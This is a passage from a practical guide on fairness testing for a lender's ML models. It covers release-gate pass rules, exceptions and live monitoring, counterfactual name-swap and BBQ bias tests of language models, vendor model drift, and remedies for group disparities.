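store all rates, intervals and results with the model version
if every group passes, or a current exception covers the others:
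    allow the release
else:
    block it and notify the person who grants exceptions
```

The gate blocks the original loan model, since group B fails and group C, with only 50 repayers, is unresolved.

### Three pass rules

Suppose the lender retrains the model and group B's true-positive rate rises to 86%. The estimated gap is now 4 points, with an interval from about 1.7 to 6.3. The model passes if the rule is that the estimate must be under 5 points, or only that the gap must not have grown since the last version. It fails if the upper end of the interval must be under 5 points.

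The table shows how often a model would pass each of the two fixed-limit rules if the lender drew a new sample of the same size (4,800 repayers from group A and 1,000 from group B).

| True gap, in points | Estimate under 5 | Upper bound under 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost always | Over 99% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 15% |
| 6 | 21% | Under 1% |
| 8 | 1% | Under 1% |

Using the estimate alone is simple to explain, but many borderline results then depend on chance. A model with a true gap of 4 points meets the requirement but fails the test about one time in five, and a model with a true gap of 6 points, which does not meet it, passes about as often.

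The upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the lender. A bad model rarely passes, but any model needs a measured gap of about 2.8 points or less to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing with a true gap of 4 points, the lender would need about 16,500 repayers from each group. A model could hardly ever pass for group C, because the upper bound would be about 8 points even if the group's measured rate were identical to group A's.

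A rule that a new version must not be worse than the current one suits a team whose model is too far over the limit to meet it yet. It also gives more precise results, because both versions score the same applicants. Suppose the new version refuses 20 of group B's repayers whom the old one approved, and approves 10 whom the old one refused. Group B's approval rate among repayers has fallen by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. If the lender had tested the two versions on separate samples, the margin would be about 3 points.

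However, a lender with a 15-point gap could keep it forever under this rule. The gap could also grow from 4 points to 10 over six releases if the rule allows a 1-point rise per release to account for chance. The team should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as with the latest one.

The configuration above combines the two fixed-limit approaches. A model passes automatically only if the upper bound is under the limit, and a person decides the unclear cases. For the model with a 4-point gap, that person might reasonably allow the release while the lender collects more data on group B. A check against the previous version works well as an additional warning.

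Any of these rules becomes weaker if the team keeps resubmitting models. If the team draws a fresh sample each time, a model with a true gap of 6 points has a 69% chance of passing the estimate rule at least once in five attempts. Attempts on one frozen test set are not independent, but a team that adjusts the model after each result can gradually fit it to that set. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a system in which developers state a pass condition and how certain they want to be of the result. Its methods can cut the number of test cases needed by up to a factor of 100. A small team can instead count its attempts and check the final candidate on fresh data.

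### Justifying the limit

Many limits are round numbers with little justification. Hossain and colleagues call theirs "pragmatic design choices" and cite earlier research, but they use 10 points for selection rates in their analysis and 5 points at the gate.

A lender can explain its limit better by expressing it as a number of people. A 5-point gap means that for every 1,000 creditworthy applicants in group B, the model wrongly refuses 50 more than it would at group A's rate. Whoever approves the limit should be willing to defend that number to those applicants. The lender can then consider how much a refusal harms an applicant, what the best available model achieves and what a stricter limit would cost.

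The limit also has to be large enough to measure. The main dataset in the paper by Hossain and colleagues has 303 patients, and about 61 of them (20%) were in the validation set. If half of those 61 were women, changing one woman's prediction would move the women's rate by more than 3 points, so a 5-point limit would mean very little.

Their example also shows why a team should choose the measure first. The original heart-disease model had no gap in error rates between men and women but a 31-point gap in selection rates, the rates of positive predictions. This is possible only if the disease was at least 31 points more common in one sex in that data. The gate therefore required nearly equal selection rates for two groups with very different rates of disease. The model that passed reportedly had a 4-point gap in selection rates and a 3-point gap in error rates. Those small gaps are hard to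 reconcile with its 86% accuracy, because on such data a model could achieve both only by becoming poor at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Two large technology companies have concluded that engineers should not choose the trade-off themselves. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that engineers cannot be expected to know enough about the setting in which a product is used. At Facebook, according to *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), product and policy staff decide how much different people's interests should count, and engineers measure whether the system achieves that balance. At the lender, the head of credit risk could set the limit after hearing from the lawyers and borrowers' representatives, while the engineers report what is technically possible. A small firm may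 not have enough staff for this, but it can at least avoid giving the decision to someone whose bonus depends on the release date.

### Who may grant an exception

A gate with no exceptions can keep a worse model in use. If the live model has a 15-point gap and the new one has an 8-point gap, the new model fails, but blocking it would leave more creditworthy people in group B without loans. If there is no official way to make an exception in a case like this, staff will probably find a way to bypass the gate.

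The person who grants exceptions should be outside the modelling team and have the authority to delay a release. The written exception should give the reason, the groups affected, the expected number of people harmed and the deadline for fixing the problem. For the 8-point gap, the expected harm would be about 80 additional wrongful refusals per 1,000 creditworthy applicants in group B. The exception also needs an expiry date, after which the decision goes to someone more senior, because otherwise nobody has a reason to review it.

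Failed tests also have to go to someone who can fix the problem. According to Bakalar and colleagues, machine-learning engineers at Facebook handle models that perform poorly, and policy staff handle policies that are too narrow. If the product's goals are the problem, its leadership may have to reconsider them. For example, if a lender's model works as designed but its lending policy excludes part-time workers, sending the result back to the engineers wouldn't help much.

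### Checks on live data

A frozen test set contains data on past applicants. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that a fairness test can mislead when its data do not match the real population. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a credit model that a team tests on US data but uses in the UK.

*Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024) calls testing during development "offline" and continuous testing of a deployed system "online." Online testing appears to be less developed in practice. At the South American company that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied, several practitioners said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting for image recognition.

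The lender cannot rerun its release test every month, because repayment takes years to observe and refused applicants have no repayment record. It can immediately track each group's selection rate, the share of applicants with no group label, and how often loan officers overrule the model. Later, it can compare repayment between groups among the people it approved, which gives each group's precision but not its true-positive rate.

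LinkedIn handles a similar problem by setting aside a small share of sessions, for example 5%, to recommend people who might be qualified but about whom the model has too little data. A lender could likewise approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see who repays. This would cost money and leave some borrowers with debts they could not pay, so it makes more sense for small loans than for mortgages.

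Alert thresholds need to allow for random variation. Suppose 200 people from group B apply each month. Chance alone can move their 45% selection rate by about 7 points in either direction. If the lender raised an alert whenever the rate left that range, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Widening the range to 11 points cuts that chance to about 3% but misses smaller changes. Combining three months of data for each check narrows the 11-point range to about 6 points.

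An alert also has to be based on the right measure, because a model can stay unfair while its data stay the same. Hossain and colleagues report a 7-point gap in selection rates during production monitoring, although their abstract gives a production figure of 5 or less. The gap exceeded their 5-point limit for release but triggered no alert. Their rule for automatic retraining used a measure of change in the data, which remained within its limit.

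### A hospital system's evaluation

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed published accounts of a fairness evaluation. It comes from UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, and evaluates a model that predicts whether a patient will visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay within 12 months. Staff use the scores to decide whom to contact about extra support, and a score of 60 or more flagged a patient for possible contact. The analysis covered 114,311 patients.

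| | Patients hospitalised | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 550 | 51.1% | 9.8% | 33.5% |
| White | 2,989 | 39.2% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Hispanic | 773 | 35.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 546 | 30.0% | 4.4% | 20.5% |

The figures can support opposite conclusions. Black patients who later went to hospital were the most likely of these groups to have been flagged, which suggests that the model worked best for them. But the model underestimated Black patients' risk relative to white patients'. Flagged Black patients were much more likely to be hospitalised than flagged white patients, and among patients with middling scores, the odds of hospitalisation were about 14% higher for Black patients.

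The model would fail the lender's 5-point limit on differences in true-positive rates, because the highest and lowest rates in the table differ by 21 points. UC Davis had not set a pass condition of this kind. It kept the cut-off score of 60, which it had originally chosen based on how many patients its staff could contact, and judged that this cut-off also reduced bias for some groups. It did change its procedures by having staff call patients at different times of the month, training them in data collection and bias, and having them report changes in the model's performance to an oversight committee. The published results concern the model's predictions, so they do not show whether more patients in any group received help.

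The analysis also left out 31,470 patients, or 21.6%, whose records lacked a risk score, gender, race or location. Gupta and colleagues found no substantive differences between patients with and without missing values, but people with incomplete records may still be the ones a health system reaches least.

Gupta and colleagues consider such an evaluation feasible with a part-time statistical analyst. To develop and apply the whole framework, a team met "bimonthly" for two years, which could mean 12 meetings or 48. If ten people, the number of authors on the paper, attended for an hour each time, the meetings alone took 120 or 480 staff hours. A lender with one model and an existing framework to copy should need far less time, most of which would probably go into agreeing on the groups, the measure and the limit.

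### Accounts from technology companies

LinkedIn's best-documented case is "People Also Viewed", a list of suggested profiles. Among profiles the model scored equally, women's led to more new connections than men's, so the model was underrating women. A correction that used gender removed this 13.3% calibration gap in tests on past data. LinkedIn then showed the corrected version to some members, which reduced the gap and raised profile actions such as clicks by 2%.

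Before releasing the correction to everyone, LinkedIn also checked whether more visibility would expose women to more unwanted contact. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests under the new version, compared with 20.3% under the old one, and reported slightly fewer of them as unwanted. Their reply rate to messages fell from 31.3% to 30.6%. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are approximate, because the same woman could appear in both versions. A lender could similarly check whether a version that approves more of group B also leads to more defaults in that group.

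LinkedIn also built its own measuring software. *LiFT* (2020) explains that, in the company's experience, existing toolkits did not handle very large systems or fit easily into its process for training and releasing models. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports an improvement in a fairness measure on a production model at Google and finds that ordinary changes, such as using a larger model, can help. Bakalar and colleagues note that the paper does not specify the exact setting.

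These accounts show that large companies can measure and reduce disparities in real products. They are weaker evidence of how often companies do so, because companies choose which cases to publish. Bakalar and colleagues observed that few organisations had been willing to share their approaches.

### Experiments with prompts and reminders

Templates that remind developers to think about fairness do not seem to achieve much on their own, so they may not be a substitute for a release gate. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined 132 documents describing published models. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% included concrete measurements. Hugging Face provided training materials on model cards, but only one of the 50 cards sampled from its site discussed ethics or bias.

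The same researchers then built DocML, a panel that appears beside a data scientist's notebook. It lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and warns the user about empty sections before export. In a one-hour study, three of the eight participants with DocML added ethical considerations, compared with none of the eight without it. The sample is too small to rule out chance. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics with or without the tool, all three would end up in the DocML group one time in ten. The three mostly noted that the model used race and ethnicity or described its possible effects, which is useful but doesn't measure a gap. Bhat and colleagues also caution that their study could not properly test the effect of prompting, because they had told both groups about model cards beforehand.

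A much larger experiment found that reminders helped, though not mainly by reducing bias. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Biased Programmers?*, 2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, predict the mathematics scores of 20,000 people. Some engineers, chosen at random, received representative training data. The rest received data that left out certain kinds of people. Some of this second group also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others received both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data.

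The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing random error. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it, and the group that received it produced worse models than the group that received only the reminder. Better training data reduced bias the most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased code, so hiring them does not replace testing.

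Developers seem to respond more when software does the comparison for them. Harrison and colleagues asked 51 data scientists to build a loan-approval model. Their software, Retrograde, showed some participants notices throughout the work, for example about missing data or differences in performance between groups. Others saw the notices only at the end or not at all. Participants who saw them throughout were far less likely to use race and other protected attributes as inputs, and their models' performance differed less between racial groups. They were also less comfortable with deploying their models. Participants without the software did not calculate this information themselves, which is a good reason to automate the test.

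*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a short story about biased lending with the Aequitas toolkit. Both led to more responsible behaviour than no intervention, without reducing accuracy. The toolkit improved the fairness measures more than the story did but required more mental effort. The study had only 12 participants across three conditions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

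All these experiments used short tasks set by researchers, and none tested a gate that could block a real release. Developers may also start to ignore notices they see every day. Showing developers the results by group while they work still seems sensible, because they can then fix a problem before it reaches the gate.

### Signs that the gate is not working

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| The limit is so loose that everything passes | No candidate has ever failed, or someone raised the limit just after a failure |
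| Staff ignore alerts | Alerts stay open with no name or decision attached, or the live gap is over the limit and nothing has changed |
| The test data are stale | Test results stay the same while live selection rates change, or the lender has entered a new market with the old test set |
| Exceptions become permanent | The same exception has been renewed more than once or has no expiry date |
| The team resubmits until it passes | The log shows many nearly identical candidates, and the last one is barely under the limit |
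| Group labels disappear | The number of people tested in a group falls from one version to the next |
| Releases bypass the gate | A live model has no stored result |

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, a team whose candidates never fail may be building good models. The lender can check whether the gate still works by occasionally running the original loan model, with its 15-point gap, through it. If that model passes, someone has loosened the limit or the test is broken.

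## Testing language models and models bought from vendors

The lender built its loan model itself, and that model gives one of two answers. Suppose the lender also screens job applications with a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to written instructions (a prompt). Before comparing groups, someone has to turn the replies into decisions or scores. The lender may also use the model to summarise complaints and draft letters, and a fair result on one task is weak evidence of fairness on the others. The language model usually belongs to another company, the provider, which runs it on its own computers and can change it at any time.

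### Question sets such as BBQ

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. According to QCRI's *BBQ*, each question describes two people who differ in an attribute such as age, race or religion, then asks about them. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a question might state that a younger and an older applicant took a computer test and ask who struggled with it. A second version adds the missing fact to check whether the model uses it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

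The tester puts every question to the model, records its choices and counts the errors. For the ambiguous questions, the usual bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that pick a person − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "cannot tell" to 900 of 1,000 questions, picks the stereotyped person 70 times, and picks the other person 30 times. Its score is 0.1 × (1.4 − 1), or 0.04. If the 100 errors were split evenly, the score would be zero. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a test that reports only accuracy can't show whether the errors follow stereotypes.

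The BBQ benchmark costs little to run and needs no data on real people. But its questions were written for US English speakers and don't resemble what a recruiter would ask the model.

### Changing only the name

A counterfactual prompt comes closer to the real task. For CV screening, the steps are:

1. Collect real CVs for the job, including plenty of borderline ones.
2. Make two versions of each, changing only the name, the pronouns and anything that repeats them, such as an email address.
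3. Draw the names from a long list for each group, so that the result does not depend on one name.
4. Send each version separately, using the prompt and settings the lender will use in practice.
5. Compare the two decisions on each CV.

In this invented example, the lender tests 600 CVs.

| | Group B name: interview | Group B name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A name: interview** | 210 | 42 |
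| **Group A name: reject** | 18 | 330 |

The model recommends an interview for 252 CVs with a group A name (42%) and 228 with a group B name (38%), a gap of 4 points. The whole gap comes from the 60 CVs whose decision changed with the name. If names made no difference, about 30 would go each way, but 42 favoured group A and 18 favoured group B. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives

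*z* = (42 − 18) / √(42 + 18) = 3.1

which is well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(42 − 18) / 600 ± 1.96 × √(42 + 18 − (42 − 18)² / 600) / 600

or 4 ± 2.5 points. If the lender had instead compared 600 CVs from group A with 600 different CVs from group B, the margin would have been about 5.5 points and the interval would have included zero. Pairing removes the differences between the CVs themselves.

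Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the lender should send one version twice. If 5% of decisions change when the name stays the same, chance may account for about 30 of the 60 reversals. But chance reversals should be split equally between the two directions, so they don't explain a split of 42 to 18. The formula treats every CV as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if the lender reuses a few names many times.

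A 5-point limit is hard to defend here because the two versions of a CV list the same qualifications, whereas real groups of applicants may differ in theirs. With a 4-point gap, 1,000 applicants would get 40 fewer interviews because they had group B names.

The size of the gap also depends on which CVs the lender includes. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of emergency calls. Six pairs, all describing violence in progress, showed almost no bias in any model. The bias came from the other nine. In the lender's test, if all 60 reversals came from 200 borderline CVs, the gap among those CVs would be 12 points. Adding 1,400 obviously strong or weak CVs to the original 600 would shrink the overall gap to 1.2 points.

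Other choices in the test can also change the result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues studied 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same demographic group had only partly overlapping effects on the replies. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the demographic group did. The test should therefore use ratings if the lender's software uses them.

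### Testing the finished application

A name swap cannot reveal that the model undervalues career breaks or foreign degrees, which may be more common in one group. To find such a disparity, the lender needs a disaggregated evaluation of the whole application:

1. Take past job applications with group labels and have recruiters rate them without seeing the names. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute because they may contain the bias the lender is looking for.
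2. Run them through everything the lender will use, including the software that reads the CV, the prompt, the model and the cut-off score.
3. Calculate the rates for each group, as in the loan table.

Any fairness toolkit can handle the third step if the replies are decisions. If they are free text, such as feedback to rejected applicants, people or a second model have to grade them first, preferably without knowing the applicant's group.

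Automated graders should be checked too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared its own grader with one from OpenAI on 250 prompts when testing whether models treat opposing political views evenly. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's grader sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them was polite but had not done what the user asked. A grader with that weakness could miss a model that gives one group courteous but useless feedback. The lender should therefore have people grade a sample and compare their grades with the automated ones.

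### Tools for language models

Several tools run ready-made question sets, including Inspect Evals, a collection of automated tests. AVID (2026), a public database of problems in AI systems, has a record of BBQ results for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano produced with Inspect Evals. The record lists only accuracy, so it has the weakness described above.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses generated open-ended questions instead of fixed templates, which lack variety, do not resemble real conversations and make it hard to tell whether a model's answers are biased or merely reflect knowledge that a bias exists. *HALF* (2025) groups tests by field, such as medicine, law and education, and combines the results into one score from 0 to 100, giving more weight to fields where errors do more harm. That score may help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it can hide a bad result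 in the buyer's own field, much as overall accuracy hid group B's.

For CV screening, a short script that swaps the names and counts how often the decision reverses will probably be more useful than any of these, because it tests the lender's own prompt on its own applicants.

### What developers report before release

The largest developers publish a system card, a longer document similar to a model card, with a new model. Their recent system cards devote little space to disparities between groups of people.

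The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Only BBQ compares groups defined by protected attributes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the political test measures whether Claude treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 summarises their bias and integrity results as similar to those of earlier models.

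OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) lists one bias test, in no more than a page. The test measures "first-person fairness", meaning whether a chatbot treats its own users differently, for example because of their names. In the study that introduced the method, OpenAI covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups and 66 tasks, mainly in English. The user of a CV-screening tool is the recruiter, not the applicant, so a model could pass this test and still reject more applicants from one group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has main sections on robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment but none on bias or fairness, though OpenAI may still have run a bias test.

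Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 that its reports on major models would discuss effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias", according to a Fortune (2025) article on the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now includes that card and many newer ones, the latest dated November 2026. But a card does not always help a buyer much. For example, the *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* refers readers to the card for a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, for known limitations.

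Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of bias tests includes tests of decisions about other people, such as job applicants or borrowers. Developers can't test every customer's prompt, but they could run a standard name-swap test for hiring and lending and publish the counts.

### Whether general benchmarks predict bias in use

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a general bias score is a poor guide to a particular application, because the same model behaves differently from task to task. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 models that respond to speech and compared how they answered speakers of different genders and accents. The average difference between groups, on the paper's measure, was about 2 when the models reviewed job candidates and about 14 when they gave advice. The ranking of the models also changed with the task, so a buyer could not choose one by its overall score alone.

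Small changes in a prompt's context also affect results. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), every model tested gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the supposed audience shifted some models' scores by 13 percentage points and barely affected others.

A model may also retain an association that it has learned not to express. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined the internal calculations of several models whose code and parameters are open to researchers. Gender, race and socioeconomic status influenced how the models represented a user's competence, even where the models' answers showed no disparity. Altering that representation directly changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task. Such a bias could therefore surface in a new setting, although the study did not establish how often this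 happens.

None of these studies followed real applicants, so the evidence that benchmarks fail to predict outcomes is indirect. It is still strong enough that a good BBQ score should not replace a test of the application. A bad score is more useful, as a reason to investigate further or choose another model.

### The same model a year later

Even a careful test of the right task can go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Every request used the same business pitch and varied only the founder's name and university. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and the other three were less prestigious ones in the same countries. Each full run combined 36 names with the six universities and repeated each of the 216 combinations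 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again five weeks later, in October. The last round used six different pitches and brought the total to 248,400 requests over 13 months. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and, starting in 2026, Anthropic.

Of the original four models, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and through the same service by the second round. The date in its name marks a version that is supposed to stay fixed, and the prompts were identical, character for character. The table shows effects on the amount invested as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

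| gpt-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects in the study found that the pattern had changed over the year (*p* = 0.005). The advantage for French names disappeared, and the advantage for elite universities fell by about a fifth. Between September and October 2026, no effect changed detectably.

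The evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. When Facchini took the stricter approach of treating the 36 names as a sample of possible names, no individual change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 replies, and Facchini chose the hypotheses for this comparison only after collecting the data. The study therefore supports the claim that an old result may no longer hold, but it cannot show how fast results usually go out of date.

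Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, though the model's name had not changed. The change remained statistically significant after the strict correction, but with only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether it was lasting or normal variation. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap between the amounts given to elite and other funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33. A company that repeated only its test of the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

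The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round after correction. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Education is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. But if other biases are as widely shared, switching providers will not remove them.

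Facchini also examined 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of six companies. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes. Stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each retired a model with three months' notice when the stated period was six. Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor and disclosed this in a changelog, but not in the model's replies. One person classified the passages with help from a language model. Privately negotiated contracts may have more generous terms.

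### When to repeat a test

A test result applies only to the model version, prompt, settings, cut-off and applicant population used in the test. The lender should repeat the full test when any of these changes, or when it starts using the model for a new job or in another language. It should also test when the provider announces that it will retire, replace or redirect the model, if possible before the change takes effect. The lender can handle these events through its release gate, as it would a new version of its own model.

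To notice if the provider replaces the model, the lender should request a fixed version and record the model name returned with each reply, though this is not always enough. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 could not easily tell whether it or a weaker model had answered. Providers also adjust filters and infrastructure without changing the model's name.

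The lender therefore needs a regular check for changes nobody announced. If a change is equally likely on any day, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average. The number of people it affects is then about

applicants per month × new gap × months between checks / 2

If 1,000 people from group B apply each month and a new 4-point gap appears, a yearly test would find it after about 240 lost interviews on average, and a monthly test after about 20. These figures assume that the test always detects the gap, whereas the 600-CV test above would detect it nearly nine times in ten. Each round takes only 1,200 requests and no new data on applicants. By this reasoning, New York City's rule allowing a year between audits of hiring tools is too lax for a language model that screens many people.

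### Buying a model from a vendor

Many companies buy a finished screening product and may not know which language model it uses. All three methods still work, because they need only inputs and outputs. With a test account, the lender can submit paired CVs and rerun past applications for which it has group labels and ratings. It can also track each group's selection rate in live use. It can't inspect the training data or find out which features the model relies on, so it may discover a disparity without learning the cause.

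The contract is the place to secure what outside testing cannot provide. The lender should ask for:

- permission to run its own fairness tests and publish or share the results
- the vendor's results for each group, with the number of people, the measure and the date
- the name and version of the underlying model in every reply
- advance notice of changes, with time to test the new version while the old one still runs
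- access to logs of past decisions
- a deadline for correcting a disparity, and a right to leave without penalty if the vendor misses it

A small lender has little chance of getting these terms from OpenAI or Google, but it may get them from a specialised vendor that wants its business. It could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, where the model changes only when the lender changes it. The lender then has to do all the testing and maintenance itself.

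Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can specify fair outcomes in advance for a model with so many uses, but that each party can have definite duties. Providers should do research and disclose what they know, and the organisations that use the models should evaluate their own application and disclose its use. This division follows what each side can control, since only the vendor knows when the model will change and only the lender knows the job, the applicants and the cut-off. Facchini objects that the user then has to answer for a model it does not control, which is a fair criticism as long as vendors promise so little. But the lender can still choose not to use the product. If a vendor will neither share results by group nor allow outside tests, the lender has no basis for telling applicants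 that the product treats them fairly.

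## What to do when a test finds a disparity

A failed fairness test changes little unless the team has already agreed how to respond. In Hossain and colleagues' pipeline, for example, a gap above the release limit raised no alert in live use. A team that has to decide how to respond just before a release will also find it easier to argue about the measure than to fix the model.

The lender can agree on the order of work in advance:

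1. Confirm that the gap is real.
2. Find the cause.
3. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
4. Retest on data that played no part in choosing the remedy.
5. Decide whether to release the model.

To confirm the gap, the team mostly needs to rule out mistakes and chance. It checks the outcome, decision and group columns for errors, looks at the confidence interval and, if it can, repeats the test on a second sample. Group B's gap is clear enough to act on, but the team needs more data before acting on group C's.

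### Finding the cause

A remedy that works for one cause of a disparity can be useless for another. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), which concerns image analysis, points out that common approaches to fairness are often incompatible because they make different assumptions about the bias. Some researchers trust the data and try to get the best performance for each group. Others assume that the training data contain misleading correlations, while still others simply force certain rates to be equal.

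For the loan model, the team should check four possible causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data on group B | Retrain with a quarter, half and all of the group's training records | Results for group B are still improving at the full amount |
| Wrong outcome labels | Compare a sample of repayment records with the original files | Errors are more common in group B |
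| Inputs that predict less well for group B | Try different cut-offs on group B's scores | No cut-off matches group A's error rates, and more data doesn't help |
| A cut-off that treats group B worse | Try different cut-offs on group B's scores | A lower cut-off matches group A's error rates |

For the data check, the team should hold group B's false-positive rate at 15% and measure what share of its repayers the model approves. If the share rises from 60% to 69% to 75% as the team adds records, more data will probably help. If it stays at about 75% throughout, the lender would waste money collecting more records of the same kind. The team should average each figure over several training runs.

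Wrong labels are harder to find. The true-positive rate cannot reveal them, because it compares the model with those same labels. Somebody has to check individual cases, for example by taking 200 recorded defaults from each group and counting the borrowers who had paid in full.

To distinguish the last two causes, the team lowers group B's cut-off until the model approves 90% of the group's repayers, as it does for group A. It then measures the share of the group's non-repayers that the model approves. If the share is 20%, as in group A, the scores rank group B's applicants well enough and the cut-off is the problem. If the share is 40%, the inputs do not separate good and bad risks as well in group B, perhaps because more of its members have short credit histories.

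The team should also compare applicants from each group who score just below the current cut-off. If 75% of them would repay in group B and only 60% in group A, group B applicants are safer borrowers at the same score, so the lender is holding group B to a stricter standard. A real lender can measure these repayment rates only if it has approved a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

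### Remedies and how they work

Remedies change the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined changed the training process and 37.9% changed the data, but these figures don't measure how well either approach works.

If there is too little data on group B, the obvious remedy is to collect more. If the inputs are weak, developers can add new kinds of information, such as rent payments for applicants with short credit histories. If the labels are wrong, developers can choose a better target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they trained models to predict chronic conditions instead of medical costs.

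Reweighting keeps the same records but makes some count more than others in training. The usual weight is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

If the training data had the same proportions as the loan table, each repayer in group B would count as 0.2 × 0.58 / 0.1, or 1.16 people, and each non-repayer as 0.84. In group A, each repayer would count as 0.97 and each non-repayer as 1.05. With these weights, both groups appear to repay at a rate of 58%, so the model is less likely to score group B lower. However, only 50% of group B would actually repay, so the new scores may overstate its members' chances of repaying. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that changing the data works with almost any model but often gives no strong guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost.

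A constraint in training makes the gap part of what the model tries to minimise:

error + *λ* × gap

where a larger *λ* means the lender will give up more accuracy for a smaller gap. Another version, adversarial training, adds a second model that tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is penalised whenever the second succeeds.

Adjusting the cut-off for each group is quick because it doesn't require retraining the model. The lender approves an applicant if the score is at least *t*<sub>A</sub> in group A or *t*<sub>B</sub> in group B, and chooses both values using data held out from training. However, the lender has to know or guess each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which can be illegal.

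Fairness toolkits include versions of most of these methods, but none of the methods can correct wrong labels on its own. If repayment records are faulty, training a model to have equal true-positive rates on them only makes it match the faulty records more evenly across groups.

### What closing the gap costs the lender

Suppose the check shows that group B's scores are good enough for a lower cut-off to match group A's error rates. Group B's true-positive rate rises from 75% to 90%, so the lender approves 150 more of its 1,000 repayers. The false-positive rate rises from 15% to 20%, so the lender also approves 50 more of its 1,000 non-repayers. If a good loan earns *g* and a default costs *c*,

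change in profit = 150*g* − 50*c*

The lender breaks even when *c* = 3*g*, that is, when a default costs three times what a good loan earns.

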